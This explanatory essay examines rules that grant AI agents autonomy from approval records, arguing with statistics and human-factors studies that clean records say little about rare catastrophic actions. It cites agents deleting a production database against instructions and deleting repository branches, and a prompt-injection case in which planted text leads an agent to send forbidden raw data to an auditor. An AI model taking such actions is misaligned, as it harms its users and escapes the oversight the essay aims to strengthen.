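# Why average approval rates are weak evidence about rare catastrophic agent actions

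## How agents are granted autonomy from records of approved actions

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending email and issuing refunds. Some of these actions can do damage, so many products require a person to approve them first. When the agent proposes an action, the software shows an approval prompt, which briefly describes the action and has buttons to accept or refuse it. The action runs only if the person accepts. Over a few weeks, these decisions build up into a record. Several companies and researchers now want to use that record to grant autonomy, letting an agent act without asking once people have approved enough of its proposals.

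*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares the agent to a new employee, who begins on supervised or reversible work and takes on more after sustained evidence of good judgment. How well the comparison holds depends on the kind of mistake. A thousand approvals are decent evidence about clumsy code and misread instructions, but much weaker evidence about actions so harmful that nobody would accept them even once, because an agent can be prone to such actions and still go a long time without taking one.

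### Approvals, action classes and harm

The approval rate is the share of an agent's proposed actions that a human reviewer accepted. It tends to be high. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). (Since August 2026 an automated classifier has checked most actions there by default, in place of the user.)

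A promotion rule gives an agent more autonomy when its record passes a stated threshold. Users already apply a rough version of this rule when they lose patience with approval prompts and stop requiring them. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either run the agent with prompts switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly.

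An action class is a group of actions counted together, such as shell commands, file edits or refunds. The choice of class matters because approvals of some actions in a class become permission for all of them. If shell commands are one class, for example, approvals for listing the files in a folder become permission to erase the folder.

A catastrophic action is one whose harm is too large to accept even once in the period considered. The usual example is deleting a company's production database, the live one that its customers depend on. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), cites an incident in which Replit's AI assistant did this despite instructions forbidding it. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense. Some actions are both catastrophic and irreversible,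 but an action can be one without the other. Sending an email with a misspelled name is irreversible but hardly matters. Taking a hospital's booking system down for a day is reversible, but the hospital may still regard it as unacceptable.

Harmful actions can look like routine work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident log in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and another attempted migrations (structural changes) on a production database. Anthropic attributed these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

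The simplest model treats each action as a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes and a fixed probability. Each action has probability *p* of being catastrophic, and no action affects the next. In real work, the probability can vary between actions, and one action can affect another. The other quantity is expected harm, the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $50 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $500,000 both have an expected harm of 50 cents.

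### One record, two agents

Suppose a coding agent has proposed 1,000 actions in a company's software repository. The reviewer approved 970 and refused 30, an approval rate of 97%, and nobody has seen a catastrophe. Suppose also that the reviewer would have recognized one, which is generous because reviewers miss a good deal in practice.

Two very different agents could have produced this record. Agent A never takes a catastrophic action. Agent B deletes the production database, or does something equally bad, once in 2,000 actions on average. B's chance of getting through a single action without a catastrophe is 1,999/2,000, or 0.9995. To get through a thousand in a row it has to manage that a thousand times:

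0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61

So B comes out of its first 1,000 actions with no catastrophe 61% of the time. A does so always. The clean record, meaning a series of counted actions with no catastrophic action observed, is therefore only about 1.65 times as probable with A as with B, which is not much to go on when the question is whether to stop reviewing. (By a statistician's shortcut, the rule of three, the record leaves open failure rates up to about 3 in 1,000, six times B's.)

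The approval rate is no better at distinguishing the two agents. Even if the reviewer refuses every catastrophic proposal B makes, B's long-run approval rate falls only from 97% to 96.95%. A slightly stricter reviewer would lower it by more.

The expected harm from A and B is quite different. Suppose each refused proposal wastes $20 of a developer's time, and a lost production database costs the company $2 million. Routine errors then cost 60 cents per action (3% of $20) for both agents. Catastrophes add nothing for A, but if nobody stops them, they add $1,000 per action for B ($2 million divided by 2,000). More than 99% of the expected harm from an unsupervised B therefore comes from an event that is missing from the record. If B runs alone for another 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is above 99%.

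Promotion rules can still be useful. They differ greatly in what they count, and some have features meant specifically to account for rare catastrophic actions.

### Four promotion rules

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, shows the general pattern. An agent moves up a level after it stays above the thresholds on every metric for a minimum period. It automatically moves down for a single category of incident when its failure rate in that category passes a limit. Four other schemes give enough detail to apply the example to them.

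Ronen Tanchum's *Trust Graduation Protocol* keeps a separate tally for each person, agent and action class. It counts only what the person did with the agent's work as evidence, not the agent's own confidence or its success in another workspace. Each outcome gets one of eight labels, and gomission, the project behind the protocol, lists their weights in the documentation for its reference software. Work that the person sent counts +1.00, approved work +0.85, and work with minor edits +0.35. A heavy rewrite counts −0.55 and a rejection −1.00.

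The weights update a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about an unknown proportion. Its two parameters behave roughly like running totals of successes and failures. The protocol starts both at 2, written Beta(2,2), which is a weak initial guess that the agent gets about half its work right. On the natural reading, positive weights then add to the first total and negative weights to the second. The software uses the updated distribution to compute a 95% credible interval, which contains the true proportion with 95% probability if the model is right. An action class needs more evidence while it has fewer than 10 samples or its interval is wider than 0.35.

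If the user sends ten pieces of the agent's work in a row, the result is Beta(12,2). Its 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.98, a width of 0.34, which is just narrow enough for the class to pass. Ten items labelled "approved" add only 8.5, giving Beta(10.5,2) and an interval from 0.60 to 0.98, which is too wide, so twelve are needed. Either way, the class meets the evidence requirement after about a dozen good outcomes, when the data are still consistent with a third of the agent's work being unacceptable. That much uncertainty may be fine for low-stakes work such as tidying a to-do list.

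Tanchum proposes letting agents act without approval only for narrow or capped internal actions. Classes of action with external effects (outside email, public posts, payments, legal acts) still require approval, whatever their record. Labeling an action a violation of trust sends its whole class into review, which halts side effects until the person clears the class.

The coding agent's 970 approvals and 30 rejections would give a mean of about 0.96 and an interval 0.025 wide. That is a precise estimate of how often the reviewer approves the agent's proposals, and it is the same for A and B.

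**The Digital Apprentice.** Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, promote an agent one skill at a time, from a sandbox where a human reviews every draft, through a stage where a human endorses each output before it takes effect, to independent work under monitoring. They divide the outputs into windows of equal length and compute a correction rate for each window, the share of outputs that needed a human correction. Promotion has these conditions:

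- The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The current rate is at or below a fixed threshold.
- If a validated quality scorer exists, a set proportion of the outputs reaches its acceptable score.
- A human has explicitly authorized the promotion.

Demotion happens automatically when the correction rate rises above a separate limit or when the system's inputs look too unfamiliar. The agent must then meet all the conditions again and obtain a new authorization.

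Suppose the coding agent's 1,000 actions fall into ten windows of 100, with five corrections in the early windows and one in the last. With a threshold of 2%, A and B both pass the tests on corrections. Taken literally, the first condition would hold back a flawless agent, because an agent with no corrections can never improve on its earlier windows. Another weakness, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking. They recommend monitoring the reviewer as well, by occasionally planting errors.

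Human authorization is the part of this scheme that could in principle distinguish A from B, since a person may know things the counts leave out. But it helps only if that person looks at something other than the correction rate.

**The AWS tiers.** AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, combines five measures into a score from 0 to 100 over the agent's last 50 actions:

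score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

Every agent starts in the lowest tier, where it can only read and list. A score of 41 to 70 allows supervised writing; 71 to 90 allows executing and modifying, with anomalies flagged for review; and 91 to 100 allows full access, audited afterward. To be promoted, an agent must score at least five points above the bottom of the new tier for the entire window, while demotion is immediate.

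A composite score like this can hide a low safety score. An agent with perfect marks on the other four measures and a safety score of 55 gets 80 + 11 = 91, which is within the range for full access. AWS addresses this with a separate minimum for safety. An agent that falls below it moves down regardless of its composite score, though the guide doesn't specify the minimum. The guide also caps the safety score based on how often the operator rejects the agent's actions, so a 30% rejection rate limits the score to 70. The coding agent, with 3% rejections, has a cap of 97, so its composite score could still reach 99.4.

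The floor improves on plain averaging, but it only takes effect when something lowers the safety score, and about 97.5% of B's 50-action windows contain no catastrophe. AWS also uses separate filters that look for destructive operations before a tool call runs, and access policies outside the agent's own process that can forbid the call.

**AgentCap's trust score.** Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, had a different danger in mind, prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or document steers an agent toward an attacker's goal. Their system checks every tool call against seven conditions, and one of these is a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. The score changes after each outcome:

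after a normal outcome: t' = t + r(1 − t)

after an anomaly: t' = t(1 − d)

By default, the score *t* starts at 0.8, with *r* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.3. A normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1, and an anomaly removes 30% of the score. An anomaly is either a request that the system refused or an executed call that the surrounding software labels anomalous. Three anomalies in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly and goes into a sandbox with no permissions after the third.

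The score recovers slowly by comparison. After one anomaly it stands at 0.56, which is 0.44 below 1, and each normal outcome multiplies that gap by 0.99. To return to 0.8, the gap must shrink to 0.20, which takes ln(0.20/0.44)/ln(0.99) ≈ 78.5 steps, so 79 normal outcomes. Under the example policy for a bank, the agent may not send money until its score is back to at least 0.8.

Under this rule, agent B has a score of almost exactly 1 after a thousand normal outcomes. If it then deletes the production database and the software labels the deletion an anomaly, the score drops to 0.7, and B keeps its write access. After 41 more normal outcomes, the score is back above 0.8 and B may send money again. At one catastrophe per 2,000 actions, B would spend about 2% of its time below the level required for payments. A person would presumably step in long before that, but the formula does not require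 it.

### Where the size of a mistake enters

The four schemes treat a small mistake and a very large one as follows, assuming that someone notices both.

| Scheme | A refused but harmless action | A deleted production database |
|---|---|---|
| *Trust Graduation Protocol* | Weight −1.00 | Weight −1.00; review of the whole class if labelled a trust violation |
| Weber and Taneja | One correction | One correction |
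| AWS | Slightly lower cap on safety | Immediate demotion if safety falls below its floor |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Score × 0.7 if it counts as an anomaly | Score × 0.7 if it counts as an anomaly |

The problem in Weber and Taneja's row is slightly less severe if their optional quality scorer is used, because its measures can include a safety boundary. But the scorer only requires a set proportion of outputs to be acceptable. If that proportion is 95%, the other 5% may fail by any margin.

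One could repair the counting by giving worse mistakes more weight. Rabanser and colleagues do something similar with a safety score, defined as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for low, medium and high. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a high average. That seems right, but the severity scale still needs care. If each action counts as one task, agent B scores 1 − 0.0005 = 0.9995, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation once in 500 tasks. The scale gives the worst violation only four times the weight of the mildest, while their dollar losses could easily differ by a factor of a hundred thousand.

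Better weights would help rank agents after something has gone wrong, but not in the 61% of cases in which B's record contains no catastrophe. A limit on what the agent may do does help in those cases, and most of these designs include one. AgentCap's payment permission covers a single call and expires after 30 seconds. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) requires human approval for legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold, whatever the agent's record. Only a human can raise an agent's level in that design, and the paper leaves open how outcomes should otherwise change it. The quickstart example for *warrantd-langgraph*, a small open-source package, lets an agent issue refunds of up to $100 on its own after a handful of clean approvals, and blocks refunds above $1,000 outright.

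The refund example shows why limits of this sort work. With a $100 cap, reviewers know the most that one unreviewed refund can cost before the agent has any record. They then need the approvals only to estimate how often the agent gets refunds wrong, and a modest number is enough for a reasonably good estimate. Without the cap, they would also have to use the approvals to judge how large the agent's worst refund might be, which approvals don't measure.

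### Average performance and rare failure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew the underlying distinction in a post on *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behavior over a long period matters. He used the definition to separate one part of the problem of training AI systems from the part that concerns catastrophes, but it also fits promotion rules well.

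He also gave it a mathematical form. Suppose a system makes *T* decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the value of the outcome, and let *k* be the delay, in decisions, before the developers can retrain the system on what it has just done. The low-stakes goal is then a total loss, compared with a system that has the right aims, of order

ρ × k × √T

Because √T grows more slowly than *T*, the loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps working. Christiano notes that the standard proof covers only mathematically well-behaved cases, but he argues that something similar should hold for neural networks. Suppose the system makes a million decisions with a delay of ten, ignoring constant factors. If the worst decision costs $5, the bound on the total loss is about $50,000, or five cents per decision, which most businesses would pay. If the worst decision costs $2 million,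 the bound still holds, but it is $20 billion, which is too large to reassure any company.

This explains why the four schemes can work well. For drafts, local file edits and small refunds, ρ is small, and the average is what a manager wants to know. A thousand reviewed actions are enough to estimate a 97% approval rate to within about one percentage point, which easily distinguishes a dependable agent from one whose work a person has to redo a fifth of the time. Keeping the count by skill or by action class, as Tanchum and Weber and Taneja do, stops an agent from earning permission to send drafts just by writing good ones. The schemes also save reviewers time. At ten seconds each, a thousand prompts take almost three hours, most of it spent on harmless actions.

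The schemes also revoke autonomy quickly, which keeps *k* small in Christiano's formula. AWS demotes agents immediately, and its emergency stop typically takes effect within seconds. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings of their trust rule and found that the agent was moved to the sandbox after one to ten anomalies, while every legitimate request in those trials still went through. Their full system, which includes the trust score, cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-5.4 from 33% to zero on AgentDojo, a standard test with 949 attack cases.

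A system can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. For promotion rules, though, large single losses are the more pressing problem, because fast demotion only limits how many bad actions follow the one that triggered it. Three mistakes before the agent is moved to the sandbox are a nuisance if it is overwriting scratch files, but if it deletes the production database, the company has already taken the loss at the first anomaly. At that point the default trust score has just fallen from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent still has write access.

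## What a human approval says about harm

The comparison of agents A and B was based on a reviewer who recognizes every catastrophe. Real reviewers decide before the action runs, from a short description, and often nobody checks later whether they were right. An approval is therefore a prediction that the action will be acceptable. If approvals count as evidence of safety when deciding whether to promote an agent, the reliability of that decision depends on how often reviewers judge dangerous actions correctly.

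### Errors in both directions

Reviewers refuse a lot of harmless work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while a coding agent is working. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. About half mentioned an overcomplicated approach or changes beyond the request, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. So most of the 30 refusals in the coding agent's record probably concern the quality or scope of its work. If the log doesn't include reasons, a manager can't tell whether one of the 30 refusals prevented a catastrophe, which would mean the agent's record isn't clean.

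Reviewers also accept harmful actions, sometimes because the harm is hard to see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains raw data that the user had forbidden the agent to send.

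Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 people who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and refused 10 of 120 harmless ones (8.3%). Another 20 saw the user's original restriction and a statement of what the action would do when combined with earlier steps. They approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests (24.2%) but also refused more harmless ones, 17 of 120 (14.2%). Overall, the better-informed group approved 55% of requests and the other group 73%, so a promotion rule based on approval rates would have given the agent a lower score when its reviewers were better informed.

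Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a similar experiment with people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action individually approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) and blocked about 6% of the required actions. Approval rates for the overreaching actions ranged from 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight to 21% for posting publicly that the user was traveling. About a third of participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

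Phoning an airport poses little danger, so the 40% overstates how often these people approved real harm. This example also shows that reviewers may not agree on what they are looking for. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even an attentive user can't judge whether a command is harmful if the prompt leaves out the relevant information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the script contains.

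### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command during ordinary work. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage.

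The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or in 13.6% of cases. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding a tester behind it would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers' refusal rate for the dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

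With this many testers, chance adds only about two percentage points of error either way. The artificial setting is a bigger concern, because testers had nothing to lose, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to catch than the overeager mistakes agents make in real work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the results whether a few people are consistently vigilant or everyone has a one-in-seven chance of noticing. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in an announcement that made the classifier the default.

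The two independent experiments found higher catch rates, about 45% with the ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study and 60% in Yan's. But their participants saw a bad request every two or three prompts, which would make anyone more alert. The 13.6% is a reasonable working figure for people clicking through a long series of mostly harmless prompts, though a particular team could do much better or worse.

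Claude Code's usage data are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. Users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in an earlier Anthropic post) but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people click through prompts by reflex. Part of it may instead reflect what users care about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. They may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Most commands are also harmless, so a careful reviewer could approve 97% of them too. The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known.

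Anthropic also studied harm in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the classifier.

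These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so neither is the rate of harm in ordinary use. The two groups of users may also have been doing different work. But if a user approved one of those harmful actions at a prompt, the action was recorded as a success. Under the *Trust Graduation Protocol*, it would add 0.85 to the agent's running total unless the user later changed the label.

### Complacency and rare targets

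Human-factors researchers call it automation complacency when people stop checking a system closely because it usually works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this with what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practices and knows about what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers can make this worse by training agents on approvals. A tired reviewer accepts plans that are confident and easy to skim, and the agent learns to produce more of them.

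Many developers say they approve agent actions without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was higher among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), so warning people about the risk may not be enough.

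People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even when they are actively searching for it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Professionals are susceptible too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

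Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people mostly keep the ability to tell a target from a harmless item, but they want more evidence before they call something a target. They may also give up the search sooner. A developer who would recognize a destructive command in a quiz can therefore still approve it when it is the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

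Feedback also seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the shift appeared when participants learned after each trial whether they were right, and largely disappeared when they didn't. Someone reviewing an agent gets lopsided feedback. After most approvals the work continues without trouble, which seems to confirm the decision, while a missed danger may surface weeks later or never.

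The exact miss rates don't apply to agent approvals, because reading a shell command is a different task from looking for a gun in an X-ray image. The low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis had targets in 1% to 30% of trials, whereas agent B proposes a catastrophe once in 2,000 actions. If the effect continues at lower rates, B's reviewer is in a worse position than the people in these experiments.

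### What experienced users do

Users hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic analysis of Claude Code in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%.

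Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step, but letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. On this view, users give the agent more autonomy because it has earned their trust, and their more frequent interruptions show that they are still watching.

The same figures could also mean that people are checking less. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, so interruptions should rise when the prompts go away, even if total scrutiny falls. People mostly give practical reasons for interrupting, such as supplying missing technical context (32%) or stopping an agent that is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant more autonomy make up for it elsewhere. More autonomy was associated with more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with greater use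 of other safeguards in none of 110.

Both readings are probably true of some users. The planted commands support the second, because the testers' catch rate fell within a single session, when the agent had done nothing to make a dangerous command more acceptable. Interrupting works well when an agent is spending half an hour on the wrong approach, but it is a poor defense against irreversible actions, because a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone reads it.

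Standing permissions take still more actions out of review. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules covered a programming language such as Python, which can do nearly anything the shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. If a company counts the resulting actions as approvals, its approval rate will include actions that nobody individually approved.

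### Correcting a clean record for missed dangers

A company can adjust its conclusion for imperfect review if it knows the catch rate *d*, the probability that a reviewer rejects a dangerous action. Let *p* be the share of the agent's proposals that are dangerous. Suppose for now that a dangerous action is recorded as dangerous only when a reviewer catches it. The probability that any one proposal is recorded as dangerous is then *p* × *d*.

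By the rule of three, *n* actions without a caught danger put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on *pd*. Dividing by *d* gives the bound on the quantity of interest:

p ≤ 3/(nd)

With a perfect reviewer, 1,000 actions give a bound of 0.3%. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, the bound rises to 3/136, or about 2.2%. If the reviewer catches 5%, it rises to 3/50, or 6%. The last column below gives the number of actions needed to bring the bound back to 0.3%.

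| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Bound after 1,000 actions | Actions needed for 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Perfect reviewer | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 89% | Anthropic's classifier | 0.34% | 1,100 |
| 60% | Yan, each action approved separately | 0.5% | 1,700 |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 0.67% | 2,200 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 2.2% | 7,400 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 6% | 20,000 |

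A thousand actions reviewed at a catch rate of 13.6% give about as much evidence as 136 reviewed perfectly. When the rate varies, the bound is 3 divided by the sum of the individual actions' catch rates. If a reviewer catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 prompts of a session and 5% after that, the average over a 200-prompt session is 8%, and a thousand actions give a bound of 3/80, or 3.75%. Actions that ran under a standing permission add nothing to the sum.

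The correction also makes agents A and B harder to tell apart. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangers and nobody notices the rest, B's chance of a clean record over 1,000 actions rises from 61% to 93%.

The obvious objection is that people would notice a missing production database. In that case the approval was wrong, but the record still ends up containing a catastrophe. If *v* is the share of missed dangers that somebody later discovers and traces to the agent, the bound becomes:

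p ≤ 3/(n[d + (1 − d)v])

When *v* is 1, the catch rate drops out and the bound returns to 0.3%. When *v* is one half and *d* is 13.6%, the bound is about 0.53%. So the larger corrections in the table apply mainly to harm that stays hidden, such as a leaked password, a backup job that the agent switched off, or the invoice rows sent to the auditor. The record is more informative about a deleted database, but the company learns that the agent can delete one only after it has happened.

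### Measuring the catch rate with seeded checks

Asking reviewers how well they are checking is unlikely to give a good value for *d*. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents on several tasks. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed the defects.

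A seeded check measures *d* directly. The company plants an approval prompt for an action it knows to be dangerous, makes sure that approving the prompt won't run the action, and counts how often reviewers refuse. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who detect it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. Weber and Taneja's advice to plant errors for reviewers applies the same idea to agents.

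The number of checks needed depends on how good the reviewer is. Twenty checks are enough if the reviewer refuses 19 of the 20 planted commands, because the 95% confidence interval for *d* then runs from about 75% to nearly 100%, and the bound after 1,000 clean actions lies between 0.3% and 0.4%.

If the reviewer refuses 3 of 20 planted commands, the interval for the catch rate *d* runs from about 3% to 38%, and the bound could be from 0.8% to 9%. With 15 refusals out of 100, the bound narrows to between 1.3% and 3.5%. Estimating a catch rate near 13.6% to within five percentage points takes about 180 checks, and to within two points about 1,100, slightly more than Anthropic used. A cautious company would use the low end of the interval for *d*. If reviewers catch none of the planted commands, the low end is zero and the approvals give no upper bound.

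A single reviewer can't easily supply 180 checks. With one planted command in every 200 prompts, which keeps danger fairly rare, the reviewer would have to judge 36,000 prompts, which takes about 100 hours at ten seconds each. Fifty developers could do it in two hours apiece, but the result would describe the average developer and could hide a few who approve everything.

Planting commands more often would be faster, but it changes the behavior being measured. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of trials. When they added 50 extra trials with a known target to a block of 250, the students found more of the real targets, apparently because targets seemed more common. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the matching kind appeared in the extra trials. The effect may not be large in every setting, since in *Comparing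 Breast Screening Protocols* planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Still, a company that measures *d* while planting commands often shouldn't apply the result to approvals it collected without planted commands.

The choice of planted commands matters just as much. Suppose they are all obvious deletions and reviewers catch 60% of them, which suggests a bound of 0.5% after 1,000 actions. If half of the agent's own dangerous commands are more like the auditor's file, and reviewers catch only 5% of those, the average catch rate falls to 32.5% and the bound rises to about 0.9%. The bound for the hidden kind alone is 6%.

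## What a record without a catastrophe proves

The corrections for missed dangers all start from the rule of three. The rule assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that every action has the same probability *p* of being catastrophic, whatever came before. When those assumptions fail, a clean record usually proves less than the rule implies.

### The rule of three

An agent gets through one action without a catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* actions with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record is. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean record would occur just 5% of the time:

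(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To get the shortcut, take natural logarithms of the first equation, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *np* is about 2.996. Rounding that to 3 gives:

p ≈ 3/n

At 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and at 99% it becomes 4.6.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized the rule in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 paper by T. A. Louis and retell one of the 1983 examples. A standard contrast dye for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients, and none reacts. The rule's upper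 bound on the new dye's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. If the new dye were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react.

As keyhole surgery spread, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of these operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were consistent with such injuries in as many as 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 operations.

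The table gives the bounds for an AI agent. The last column is the chance that agent B, which takes a catastrophic action once in 2,000 actions on average, would take no catastrophic action in a record of that length.

| Clean actions | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | Chance of this record with agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% (1 in 4) | 30% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% (1 in 34) | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% (1 in 334) | 0.3% | 61% |
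| 10,000 | 0.0300% (1 in 3,340) | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (1 in 1 million) | 0.0001% | Practically zero |

The shortcut gives a slightly high value for very short records, but by 100 actions it is within 2% of the exact value. Ten thousand clean actions are strong evidence against agent B, which would almost certainly have failed by then, but weak evidence against an agent that fails once in 50,000 actions. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many clean actions, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions every working day needs about 12 years to lower the bound to one in a million.

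### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. If a company applies the rule to many agents, with test lengths fixed in advance, the bound it calculates will be below the agent's true failure rate at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular agent with 1,000 clean actions has a 95% chance of failing less than 0.3% of the time. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common errors, rejects that reading of a confidence interval.

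As an extreme case, suppose a company tests 1,000 agents for 299 actions each, and every agent takes a catastrophic action once in 100 actions on average. About 50 agents will finish with a clean record. The 95% upper bound on their rate of catastrophic actions is 0.997%, just below the true rate of 1%, so it is wrong for all 50. The bounds for the other 950 are correct because their failures raise them above 1%. The overall error rate is 5%, as 95% confidence allows, but every error is about an agent with a clean record.

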